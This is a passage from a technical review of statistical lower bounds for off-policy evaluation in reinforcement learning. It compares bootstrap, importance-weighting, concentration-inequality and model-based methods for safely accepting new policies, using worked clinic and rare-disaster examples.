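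Weighted importance sampling removes the protection, and in the example with the risky action it gives an estimate of 1. Thomas got his tightest bounds by combining BCa with a weighted per-decision estimator, but with few episodes this estimator mostly reflects the behaviour policy's performance. He used logs from a gridworld policy with a performance of about 0.97 to evaluate a policy with a performance of about 0.90. With small logs, the average lower bound was above the evaluated policy's true performance.

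Thomas considers this tolerable because the bound is still a reasonable lower bound for the behaviour policy. A worse policy would therefore seldom seem better than the one that produced the log. This argument holds only if the baseline is at least as good as every behaviour policy. Daedalus keeps its baseline fixed, so the condition fails once better policies start collecting data. The weighted estimator could then produce a bound that describes one of those better policies instead of the candidate, and Daedalus could accept a candidate worse than the initial policy.

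SPIN is more exposed to unsafe errors because Chandak and colleagues allow negative rewards. Suppose rewards are never positive and the baseline's performance is −1. A candidate policy that hardly ever takes the logged actions gets an estimate near zero for every episode. The residuals are also near zero, so the candidate's lower bound is near zero too, well above the baseline's upper bound. Held-out data don't prevent this, because the test episodes don't contain the candidate's actions either.

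When returns are positive and large weights are missing from the sample, the upper bound on the baseline is too low, which makes the test too easy to pass. The baseline's weights are 1 in episodes that it generated itself, so the problem comes from episodes that later policies generated. Thomas explains how to avoid this problem with upper bounds in general, by replacing each return G with 1 − G before weighting, finding a lower bound L′ on the average, and using 1 − L′ as the upper bound. Any missing large weights then make the upper bound too high, which is safe.

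Neither remedy fully protects a forecast. A straight-line forecast for the next episode gives negative weight to roughly the first third of a long log, so the forecast is higher when a large value is missing from that part.

### Weights with infinite variance

The bootstrap's large-sample theory assumes that the weighted returns have finite variance. This is always true when there are finitely many actions, a limit on episode length and a minimum probability for each action. When actions are continuous, the variance can be infinite.

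Suppose an old and a new policy each draw an insulin dose from a normal distribution. If the new policy has the same average dose as the old one but at least √2 times its standard deviation, the importance weight has infinite variance after a single dose. The consistency theorem for SPIN doesn't cover this case, because the density of a normal distribution has no positive lower bound.

Athreya showed in 1987 that the ordinary bootstrap of a mean can fail when the variance is infinite, however large the sample. If the tail is heavy enough, the largest observation makes up a substantial share of the total even in a large sample. Some resamples omit that observation and others include it several times, so the spread of the resampled means depends on its size and doesn't stabilise as the log grows. Drawing resamples much smaller than the log can make the bootstrap valid again, but the bound then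 needs a correction for the difference in size.

### The wild bootstrap in short logs

The wild bootstrap flips the signs of the residuals, so it needs a reasonable number of them, and they must be about as large as the real errors.

In the earlier example with five episodes, the percentile bound can't go below 0.786, the lowest of the 32 artificial forecasts, so asking for 99.9% confidence gives the same bound as asking for 97%.

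The size of the residuals is a more serious problem. If there are as many time features as episodes, the fitted curve passes through every estimate. All the residuals are then zero, so flipping their signs changes nothing and the percentile bound equals the forecast. For example, if the estimates from two episodes are 0.5 and 0.6, a straight line through them gives a forecast of 0.7 for the next episode, and the "95%" lower bound is also 0.7. If the errors are symmetric, such a bound is too high half the time.

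The residuals are still too small when there are slightly more episodes than features. With k episodes, d features and equal noise variance in every episode, the squared residuals average 1 − d/k of the noise variance. When the fit is a straight line, the residuals shrink most at the two ends of the log, and one of those ends holds the latest episodes, which influence the forecast most. The table shows how much of the forecast's true variance the wild bootstrap reproduces on average when a straight line forecasts the next episode.

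| Episodes | Share of the true variance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 50 | 95% |

We can calculate the error rates exactly for a straight line fitted to three episodes with normally distributed errors. The percentile bound is meant to be too high 5% of the time, but it is too high 30% of the time. The studentised bound is too high 24% of the time. A bound from the t table would have the correct 5% rate, but its margin is almost six times that of the studentised bound.

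These cases matter for SPIN because its batches are small. As printed, the algorithm runs its first safety test on one to four episodes. Chandak and colleagues' proof requires more episodes than features, and a Fourier curve with two frequencies has five features, counting the constant. An implementation therefore has to wait for several batches before its first test. Testing at the minimum of six episodes would be a mistake, because the margin is close to zero there.

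### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

The theorems behind bootstrap bounds describe what happens as the number of episodes grows without limit. For example, *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, bootstrap intervals are accurate in the limit when the estimates use learned models or value functions instead of importance weights. None of these theorems gives a number of episodes that is enough for every problem.

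A better resampling scheme can't remove the difficulty. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no useful confidence bound on a mean can hold for every distribution with a finite mean. The argument extends the disaster example:

1. Suppose some method gives a valid 95% lower bound for every such distribution, at a fixed number of episodes n.
2. Take any policy and add a disaster with a tiny probability ε. Make the disaster so bad that the policy's performance falls below −1,000,000.
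3. The method is valid for the altered policy, so at least 95% of that policy's logs must give a bound below −1,000,000.
4. If ε is small enough, the altered policy's logs almost never contain the disaster, and they are otherwise just like logs of the original policy.
5. The original policy must therefore also get a bound below −1,000,000 in almost 95% of its logs, however good it is.

The same argument works for any number in place of −1,000,000, so a method that protects against every possible disaster must nearly always give a useless bound.

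Knowing the lowest possible return is enough to avoid this result, because the disaster in step 2 then can't be arbitrarily bad. The highest possible return needn't be known, since an unexpectedly good outcome can't make a lower bound wrong. This suits importance-weighted returns, which have an obvious minimum of zero after rescaling but often an extremely large maximum.

### Bounds that hold for any number of episodes

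Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest bound that is valid for any sample size. If the n values are independent and lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − α the true average is at least

X̄ − b √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

In the disaster example, returns span a range of 101. With 50 disaster-free episodes, the 95% bound is 1 − 17.5 = −16.5, which is valid but looser than necessary. A policy with a disaster probability of 5.8% would produce 50 disaster-free episodes 5% of the time, and its performance would be 1 − 101 × 0.058 ≈ −4.87. A valid bound computed from this log can therefore be as high as −4.87.

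Hoeffding's bound was useless for the mountain-car log because of the factor b. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance, which lets it divide b by n instead of √n. Anderson's bound, published in 1969 and sharpened by Massart in 1990, avoids b. In effect, it replaces the highest values in the sample with the lowest possible value. The fraction it replaces is √(ln(2/α) / (2n)), which is 13.6% for 100 episodes at α = 5%. This makes the bound much lower when a few large weights account for most of the average.

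In Thomas's gridworld tests, Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality never gave a lower bound above zero. The returns could not be negative, so these bounds were uninformative. Anderson's bound did much better.

Thomas and colleagues' concentration inequality usually did better still. It applies the empirical Bernstein inequality to the capped returns Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c), where c is the threshold. With V the sample variance of the Yᵢ, the bound is

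L = Ȳ − √( 2V ln(2/α) / n ) − 7c ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

Raising the threshold c keeps more of the real performance but enlarges the last term. At α = 5% that term is about 8.6c/(n − 1), so a threshold of 10 lowers the bound by 0.05 even with 1,700 episodes.

The threshold must not depend on the episodes used to compute the bound. The 2015 paper reserves 5% of the data for choosing it, and Thomas's dissertation reserves 20%. Thomas points out that Bottou and colleagues had earlier chosen their threshold from the same data they used for the bound, which made their guarantee only approximate.

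Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller developed tighter bounds on the mean in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021). They prove that their bounds hold for any distribution on a known interval, and that one of them is at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample. On the log with 50 disaster-free episodes, their construction gives a bound of −4.87.

Betting offers another route, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set out in *Estimating Means of Bounded Random Variables by Betting* (2024). To test whether a policy's performance could be as low as m, imagine a gambler who can buy tickets at a price of m that pay the return of the next episode. If the gambler spends a fraction f of their money on tickets, it is multiplied by

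1 − f + f × X/m

If the true average is m or less, the tickets are worth no more than their price, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance of ever multiplying the starting sum by 20 is then at most 1/20, so if the gambler does, we can reject m at the 5% level. The lower bound is the smallest m that we can't reject.

For the 50 disaster-free episodes, returns are rescaled so that −100 becomes 0 and 1 stays unchanged. A gambler who always stakes everything multiplies the starting sum by m⁻⁵⁰, which reaches 20 when m = 0.942, giving a bound of −4.87 on the original scale. But a single disaster would bankrupt that gambler. Always staking half avoids bankruptcy but lowers the bound from the same episodes to −10.1. Practical methods choose each stake using only earlier episodes. They require returns to be non-negative but need no upper limit, and the bound remains valid if the operator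 checks it after every episode.

### The price in episodes

The next table compares the number of episodes needed for a 95% margin of 0.05 when performance is between 0 and 1. The normal approximation gives roughly the number that a t-test or bootstrap would need when it works properly.

| Largest possible weighted return | Standard deviation | Normal approximation | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
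|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11 | 600 | 260 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 271 | 600 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,080 | 60,000 | 5,900 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,080 | 600 million | 196,000 |

In the last row, capping with a threshold of 20 greatly reduces the number of episodes needed, to about 13,000, and lowers the average by at most 0.013. That is still 12 times as many episodes as the normal approximation requires.

Thomas gives a more realistic example from simulated advertising. The current policy had a click rate of 0.432% and the new one a rate of 0.496%. With 100,000 visitors, his inequality gave a 95% lower bound of 0.447%, enough to confirm an improvement. A company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that much data, but a clinic with 50 patients can't.

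Drift widens the margin further. A forecast is a weighted sum of independent estimates, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound it too, provided that the assumed trend is correct. With a long log, a straight-line forecast again needs four times as many episodes as a plain average to reach the same margin. With the five episodes of the earlier example and estimates between 0 and 1, the margin would be 1.28, wider than the whole range.

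### Is the bootstrap's error worth worrying about?

Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds by arguing that the error from approximation may be small compared with the error from assuming a stationary environment, an assumption that even the exact bounds make. They note that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because visitors' behaviour changes.

SPIN's recommender experiments give this argument some support, since ignoring the drift caused far more violations than SPIN's approximate bounds did. An exact bound would not fix a method that ignores the drift, because it would still bound the wrong average.

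But comparing the two errors does not show that either is small. In the disaster example the environment is stationary, and the bootstrap bound is still wrong 60.5% of the time. Drift would add to that error. The defence is convincing when the log is large and includes the outcomes that matter, as it may in advertising, where the worst result is no click. It is weak for medical treatment, where a log of 50 patients may not include a rare fatal reaction. Thomas mentions the common advice that an average of 30 or more observations is close enough to normal, but the averages in the disaster example and of the 20-step weights are far from normal.

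### Checks before relying on a bound

The average importance weight can serve as a warning sign because it should be close to 1. If it is 0.04, the log lacks the episodes that matter most for the new policy. An average near 1 is reassuring only if it doesn't depend on one or two episodes, so the operator should also remove the episode with the largest weight and recompute the bound.

For rare disasters, the operator has to supply the worst possible return, because the log doesn't contain it. A crude remedy is to add one artificial episode with that return before resampling. With 50 disaster-free episodes, this changes the percentile bound from 1 to −4.94, close to the exact answer of −4.87. In the disaster example, it keeps the error rate below 10% for every log size up to 1,000 episodes. The remedy has no general guarantee, and it doesn't address missing importance weights.

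For the wild bootstrap, the log should contain many times more episodes than time features. It also helps to divide each residual by one minus its episode's leverage, which offsets the shrinkage of the residuals. An episode's leverage is how far its fitted value moves when its own estimate rises by 1. In the three-episode case, the correction reduces the percentile bound's error rate from 30% to 9%. With only two episodes, the leverage is 1 and the residual is 0, so the correction can't fix the bound.

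Thomas also suggests plotting the lower bound at every confidence level, which he calls a risk quantification plot. He proposed it to show how bad a new policy might be, but it can also show when the bootstrap has too few episodes. The bound should keep falling as the confidence level rises. If it levels off at 97%, as in the example with five episodes, the log can't support a bound at 99% confidence.

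The most thorough check is to simulate the whole procedure. The operator can build an artificial problem with the same number of episodes, similar importance weights and a known true performance, then count how often the bound exceeds that performance. The simulation should include outcomes worse than any in the log, because one that only reproduces the logged returns would omit the same unseen outcomes as the bootstrap.

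## Can learned models of the environment tighten the bounds?

Importance weighting makes no assumptions about how the environment works, but a few huge weights can dominate its estimates. An operator can instead use the log to learn a model of the environment and simulate the new policy in it. The simulated episodes come from the new policy, so they need no weights, and the estimate usually varies much less. But if the model is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and resampling the log may not reveal the error.

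### A narrow bound around the wrong value

Suppose a clinic has a log of 900 patients, with 300 at each of three doses. On a health score from 0 to 1, the true average is 0.3 at dose 1, 0.8 at dose 2 and 0.4 at dose 3, where side effects set in. Individual scores at each dose have a standard deviation of 0.1. The current policy picks doses uniformly at random, so its performance is 0.5. The new policy always gives dose 3, so its performance is 0.4.

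The clinic's model assumes that the score changes linearly with dose. The best-fitting line through the logged data predicts a score of 0.55 at dose 3. Nearly every resample gives almost the same line, because dose 2 does well and dose 3 does badly in all of them. Nearly all the resampled predictions are therefore close to 0.55, which is 0.15 too high.

| Method | Typical estimate | 95% lower bound, 900 patients | 95% lower bound, 90,000 patients |
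|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.40 | 0.368 | 0.397 |
| Straight-line model | 0.55 | 0.532 | 0.548 |
| Model plus weighted errors | 0.40 | 0.385 | 0.398 |

With the straight-line model, the clinic would switch to a worse policy, and more data would only make the clinic more confident in it. The last row adds the importance-weighted average of the model's errors to its prediction, as Liu and colleagues did with outdated data. This removes the bias, and the bound is still tighter than with importance weighting alone. The poor fit would be obvious in a plot of three doses, but it is much harder to see when the state consists of dozens of numbers.

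### Refitting a model on every resample

In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum propose two bootstrap methods that use a learned model. The first, model-based bootstrapping, works like this:

1. Draw n whole episodes from the log with replacement.
2. Fit a model of the starting states and of the transitions from one state to the next.
3. Simulate many episodes of the new policy in the model and average their returns.
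4. Repeat 2,000 times and take a low percentile of the averages.

The method doesn't use importance weights, so it works when the behaviour policy's action probabilities are unknown, as with doctors' past decisions. It also suits new policies that always take the same action in a given state, for which most importance weights can be zero.

Hanna and colleagues identify two sources of bias. The first is missing data. If the log has no examples of an action in some state, the model's prediction there rests on an assumption, and a pessimistic assumption is safe because it lowers the bound. The second is more serious. If no model of the chosen type can match the environment, as with the clinic's straight line, the bias remains however long the log is.

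They also prove a limit on the bias. Let G be the largest possible return and K the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy's real episodes and its simulated ones. Then

|model's estimate − true performance| ≤ 2√2 × G × √K

The log contains no episodes from the new policy, but importance weighting can express K as an average over the behaviour policy's episodes. K also splits into the model's errors at each step. The bias is therefore small if the model predicts transitions well in the situations the new policy would encounter, even if it predicts badly elsewhere.

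The limit is too loose to subtract from a bound. Suppose the model's predicted next state is off by only 1.4% of the standard deviation of the environment's random noise at each of 100 steps. K is then about 0.01, and the bias could be as much as 28% of the largest possible return. The proof uses a looser version of Pinsker's inequality than the standard one. Tightening its steps would reduce the limit to a quarter of this, or 7%, which is still larger than most improvements an operator might hope to confirm.

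Hanna and colleagues suggest checking the model on held-out episodes and weighting its prediction errors with importance weights. This is sensible, but with long episodes the check depends on the same noisy weights that using a model was supposed to avoid.

### The weighted doubly robust bootstrap

The second method bootstraps the weighted doubly robust estimator, which Thomas and Brunskill had recently developed. This estimator uses the model only to reduce the noise that importance weighting introduces.

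Let v̂(s) be the model's prediction of the new policy's future rewards from state s, and q̂(s, a) the same prediction if the policy first takes action a. For episode i, let wᵢₜ be the product of the probability ratios up to step t, as before. Dividing it by the sum of the same weights over all n episodes gives the normalised weight ωᵢₜ. The estimate is

Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ωᵢₜ rᵢₜ − Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ( ωᵢₜ q̂(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ) − ωᵢ,ₜ₋₁ v̂(sᵢₜ) )

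The first sum is the weighted per-decision estimate. The second is a control variate, a quantity that averages roughly zero and tends to rise and fall with the noise, so subtracting it removes some of that noise. At the start of an episode, ωᵢ₀ must be 1/n. The paper prints it as 1, which would count the model's starting predictions n times.

Rearranging the terms shows more clearly what the estimator does:

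average of v̂(sᵢ₁) + Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ωᵢₜ ( rᵢₜ + γ v̂(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − q̂(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ) )

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for every logged step that differed from what the model predicted. Suppose the model predicts 5 for an action, but the action earns 1 and leads to a state that the model values at 3. With γ = 1, the correction for that step is 1 + 3 − 5 = −1, multiplied by the step's weight. If the model is accurate and the environment has little randomness, the corrections are small, so even large weights add little noise. If the model predicts zero everywhere, only the weighted per-decision estimate remains.

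A wrong model therefore makes the estimate noisier, but the corrections cancel its errors as the log grows, provided v̂(s) is the average of q̂(s, a) over the new policy's actions. With few episodes, the normalised weights still bias the estimate towards the behaviour policy's performance, as with other weighted estimators.

Hanna and colleagues save computation by fitting one model to the whole log and using it in every resample, so the resamples do not reflect how much the model would vary from log to log. The corrections limit the harm this causes.

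### Two tests, one with a deliberately wrong model

Hanna and colleagues compared 95% lower bounds from their methods with those from bootstrapped importance weighting. They used logs of many sizes, starting from two episodes, and measured the true performance with a million simulated episodes.

The first task was mountain car, with episodes of up to 100 steps. The behaviour policy chose actions at random, and the new policy reached the goal in about 35 steps. The model was a table of observed transitions, and it kept the car in place after any action missing from the log. This is pessimistic because every step subtracts a point.

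Across 400 logs of each size, the bounds from both methods approached the true performance with fewer episodes than those from importance weighting alone. They were too high in far fewer than 5% of logs, although with two episodes every method's rate could exceed 5%. With small logs, the pessimistic assumption lowered the model-based bound, and the weighted per-decision estimator gave a tighter one.

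The second task, CliffWorld, had continuous states. An agent steered around cliffs towards a goal, and the behaviour policy was a noisier version of the new one. The true dynamics were linear. Hanna and colleagues fitted one model that could represent these dynamics and another that could not, because it used the square and cube of each state variable but not the variable itself.

Both methods quickly gave tight bounds when the model was right. When it was wrong, the model-based bound settled well below the true performance. This downward bias was safe, but the clinic example shows that a wrong model can just as easily bias the bound upward. The doubly robust bound recovered as the log grew, although with fewer episodes it was looser than the weighted per-decision bound, which uses no model.

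Each CliffWorld error rate comes from 100 logs, so a true rate of 5% could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 1% to 9%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how tight the bounds are than about how often they fail.

Hanna and colleagues recommend the doubly robust method when the model's quality is uncertain. They prefer ordinary importance weighting when the model is known to be poor, and concentration inequalities when safety requires a strict guarantee and there is enough data.

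### When resampling works for value estimates

An operator can also learn the values directly, without a model of the transitions. Fitted Q-evaluation starts at the last step of the episode and fits a function that predicts the reward from the state and action. It then works backwards, fitting at each step the reward plus the predicted value of the next state under the new policy. Once it reaches the first step of the episode, it averages the predictions over starting states to estimate the new policy's performance. When the states and actions can be listed in a table, this gives the same answer as a model-based estimate.

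Neither estimate is a simple average, so the usual bootstrap theory does not automatically apply. In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum prove that the intervals are accurate in large logs if rewards are bounded and every state and action the new policy might reach has at least some fixed positive probability of appearing in the data.

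The coverage condition matters because the estimate has to change smoothly when the data change slightly. If the new policy often takes an action that appears only once in the log, about 37% of resamples omit that action, and the estimate in those resamples depends on whatever default the operator chose. In the rest, it depends on the single recorded outcome. The spread of the estimates across resamples then depends as much on the default as on the environment. The condition almost never holds when states are continuous.

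Kostrikov and Nachum propose two corrections. The first blends the observed frequencies with a default, so that a rare action changes the estimate gradually. For a reward r after action a in state s, the blended probability is

( share of data with s, a and r + κ × default probability of r ) / ( share of data with s and a + κ )

where κ is a small positive constant. The transition probabilities get the same treatment. With this change, the bootstrap works whatever the coverage, but the interval is for the blended estimate, which differs from the policy's true performance. For neural networks, Kostrikov and Nachum use weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, to similar effect.

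The second correction addresses small logs, in which resamples vary too little. It adds two copies of every logged step, one with a slightly higher reward and one with a slightly lower reward. In the experiments, the shift was a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation, which increases the variance of the rewards by only about 4%. The correction can still have a large effect, because it adds variation to actions whose logged rewards were all identical.

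They tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which some moves end the episode, using 200 logs of each size. Without added noise, the intervals contained the true value far too rarely when logs had fewer than 50 episodes. With the noise, coverage was close to the intended level and usually slightly above it.

The experiments also included three simulated robots with continuous movements. Fitted Q-evaluation gave useful intervals from small logs, but without weight decay some were far from the true value. The model-based intervals diverged without similar restrictions, and even with these restrictions some missed the true value on HalfCheetah, a running robot. Each plot of these results summarises five runs, which are too few to measure coverage.

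Kostrikov and Nachum also tried a popular shortcut, which is to train several networks on the whole log and treat their disagreement as the margin of error. It gave poor intervals in their initial experiments. One possible reason is that the networks differ because of their random starting points, and this variation need not match the variation between logs. In the clinic, for example, least squares fits the same straight line to the same 900 patients every time, so an ensemble of these lines would have no spread.

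### Why the bootstrap should draw whole episodes

Kostrikov and Nachum's theorem assumes that the log consists of independent transitions, each a single step from one state to the next. Steps within an episode are not independent, so the bootstraps described earlier resample whole episodes. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compared the two ways of resampling on Cliff Walking, a grid with a cliff along one edge. Resampling whole episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of the estimation error, while resampling single transitions gave an irregular, clearly wrong distribution.

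For example, suppose an agent bumps into a wall twice before the same action moves it on. A resample of single transitions may include the bumps but omit the successful move, so the agent appears to stay at the wall forever, losing a point at every step. A resample of whole episodes always includes the successful move along with the bumps.

Hao and colleagues prove that, when the bootstrap resamples whole episodes, its error distribution converges to the true one for value functions that are linear in a fixed set of features. In large logs, their estimator also has the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator could achieve. The proof requires adequate coverage and policy completeness, which means that the features can represent the rewards and that averaging any representable function over the next state and action gives another representable function. The clinic's straight line isn't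 policy complete, because it can't represent the average reward at each dose.

Refitting values on every resample is slow, so they also propose a faster version. It picks a small subset of distinct episodes, about ten from a log of 100, then draws 100 episodes from that subset with replacement. It compares the estimate from those 100 draws only with the estimate from the subset itself. Repeating this with many subsets gave similar intervals in much less time.

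On Cliff Walking, Hao and colleagues' 90% intervals were far narrower than those from a concentration inequality and nearly as narrow as intervals based on the true error distribution. With ten episodes, the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and the researchers advise having more than 50. Their advice comes from problems without rare disasters. Problems where such disasters can occur may require far more episodes.

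Their last test used a simulator of sepsis patients in intensive care, with a neural network as the value function. They evaluated two treatment policies on the same resamples, which shows how strongly the two estimation errors are correlated. A safety test can use this correlation to bound the difference in performance between a candidate and the baseline directly.

### Testing a policy while it is still learning

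*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) uses these bounds in a complete procedure. An existing controller keeps running and supplies batches of episodes. The algorithm splits each batch in two, using one part to improve its policy and the other to compute a bootstrap lower bound on that policy's performance. It deploys the policy once the bound exceeds the controller's estimated performance.

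Each test uses fresh episodes, as in Daedalus, but the risk of a mistake still accumulates over repeated tests.

The procedure was tried on mountain car with batches of 300 episodes, 20 for learning and 280 for the test. The controller was a partly trained policy that moved at random 30% of the time. The candidates came from three learning methods: one that imitated the controller, one that stayed fairly close to it, and Double DQN, which had no such restriction. The imitator could at best match the controller, while the other two outperformed it.

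Bootstrapped weighted importance sampling detected no improvement in ten rounds. The model-based and doubly robust bounds both confirmed that Double DQN's policy was better in the fourth round, after 1,200 episodes. Radi and colleagues found that importance sampling was most accurate for the imitator, whose action probabilities were closest to the controller's.

The results are averages over 40 runs and don't include the number of wrongly deployed policies. Mountain car also suits a learned model, because the car's movements have no randomness in the standard version. *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) later applied this kind of test to a wider range of tasks and to real medical data.

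### Generating new logs from the model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, go a step further and resample nothing from the log directly. Their September 2026 method is for problems with a limited number of states and actions:

1. From the whole log, estimate how often each action in each state leads to each next state, separately for each step of the episode.
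2. Run the behaviour policy in this estimated environment to generate an artificial log of n episodes.
3. Estimate the new policy's performance from the artificial log, and subtract the estimate from the real log.
4. Repeat many times and use the percentiles of these differences to set the interval.

The second step runs the behaviour policy to imitate how the log was produced. If that policy is unknown, its observed action frequencies can replace it. An artificial episode can join the beginning of one logged episode to the end of another, so the method can also use fragments of episodes, which earlier episode-level bootstraps could not use.

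Wang and colleagues prove that the distribution of the differences converges to the true error distribution, so coverage approaches the intended level as the log grows. The behaviour policy must have some chance of reaching every state and action that the new policy uses, at the same step of the episode.

They compared their method with the two older schemes on a ten-step problem with two states and on Cliff Walking with random slips. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value when the behaviour policy differed from the new one, with their average width in brackets.

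| Problem and episodes | Whole episodes | Single transitions | Generated logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, 50 | 91% (2.98) | 93% (3.29) | 89% (2.13) |
| Two states, 100 | 92% (1.53) | 93% (1.77) | 93% (1.36) |
| Cliff Walking, 50 | 93% (944) | 99% (2,370) | 72% (687) |
| Cliff Walking, 100 | 99% (66.5) | 100% (264) | 86% (95.9) |
| Cliff Walking, 200 | 94% (5.56) | 90% (5.54) | 88% (5.57) |
| Cliff Walking, 500 | 93% (3.52) | 95% (3.49) | 95% (3.50) |

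On the two-state problem, generating new logs gave clearly narrower intervals with about the same coverage. On Cliff Walking, the method's coverage was too low until the log had 500 episodes. With 100 episodes, its intervals were wider than those from resampling whole episodes, yet they missed the true value more often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the low coverage, but their conclusion that the method consistently beats episode resampling in small off-policy logs does not fit these figures.

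Each figure comes from only 100 logs, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance, but 72% and 86% are far below the target. Each interval also uses only 100 artificial logs, which makes its endpoints noisy. Because the intervals are two-sided, the figures do not show how often the lower endpoint was too high, which is the error that would lead an operator to deploy a worse policy.

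When the states fit in a small table, the warning about resampling single transitions matters mainly if data are scarce. In the same experiments, when the new policy itself had generated ten episodes of Cliff Walking, resampling transitions gave 95% intervals with an average width of 117, compared with 20 for resampling whole episodes. With 500 episodes, the two widths were almost the same.

The method lets the environment change from step to step within an episode but assumes that every episode follows the same pattern. The other model-based and value-based bootstraps make this assumption too, so none of them replaces SPIN's forecasts when the environment drifts between episodes.
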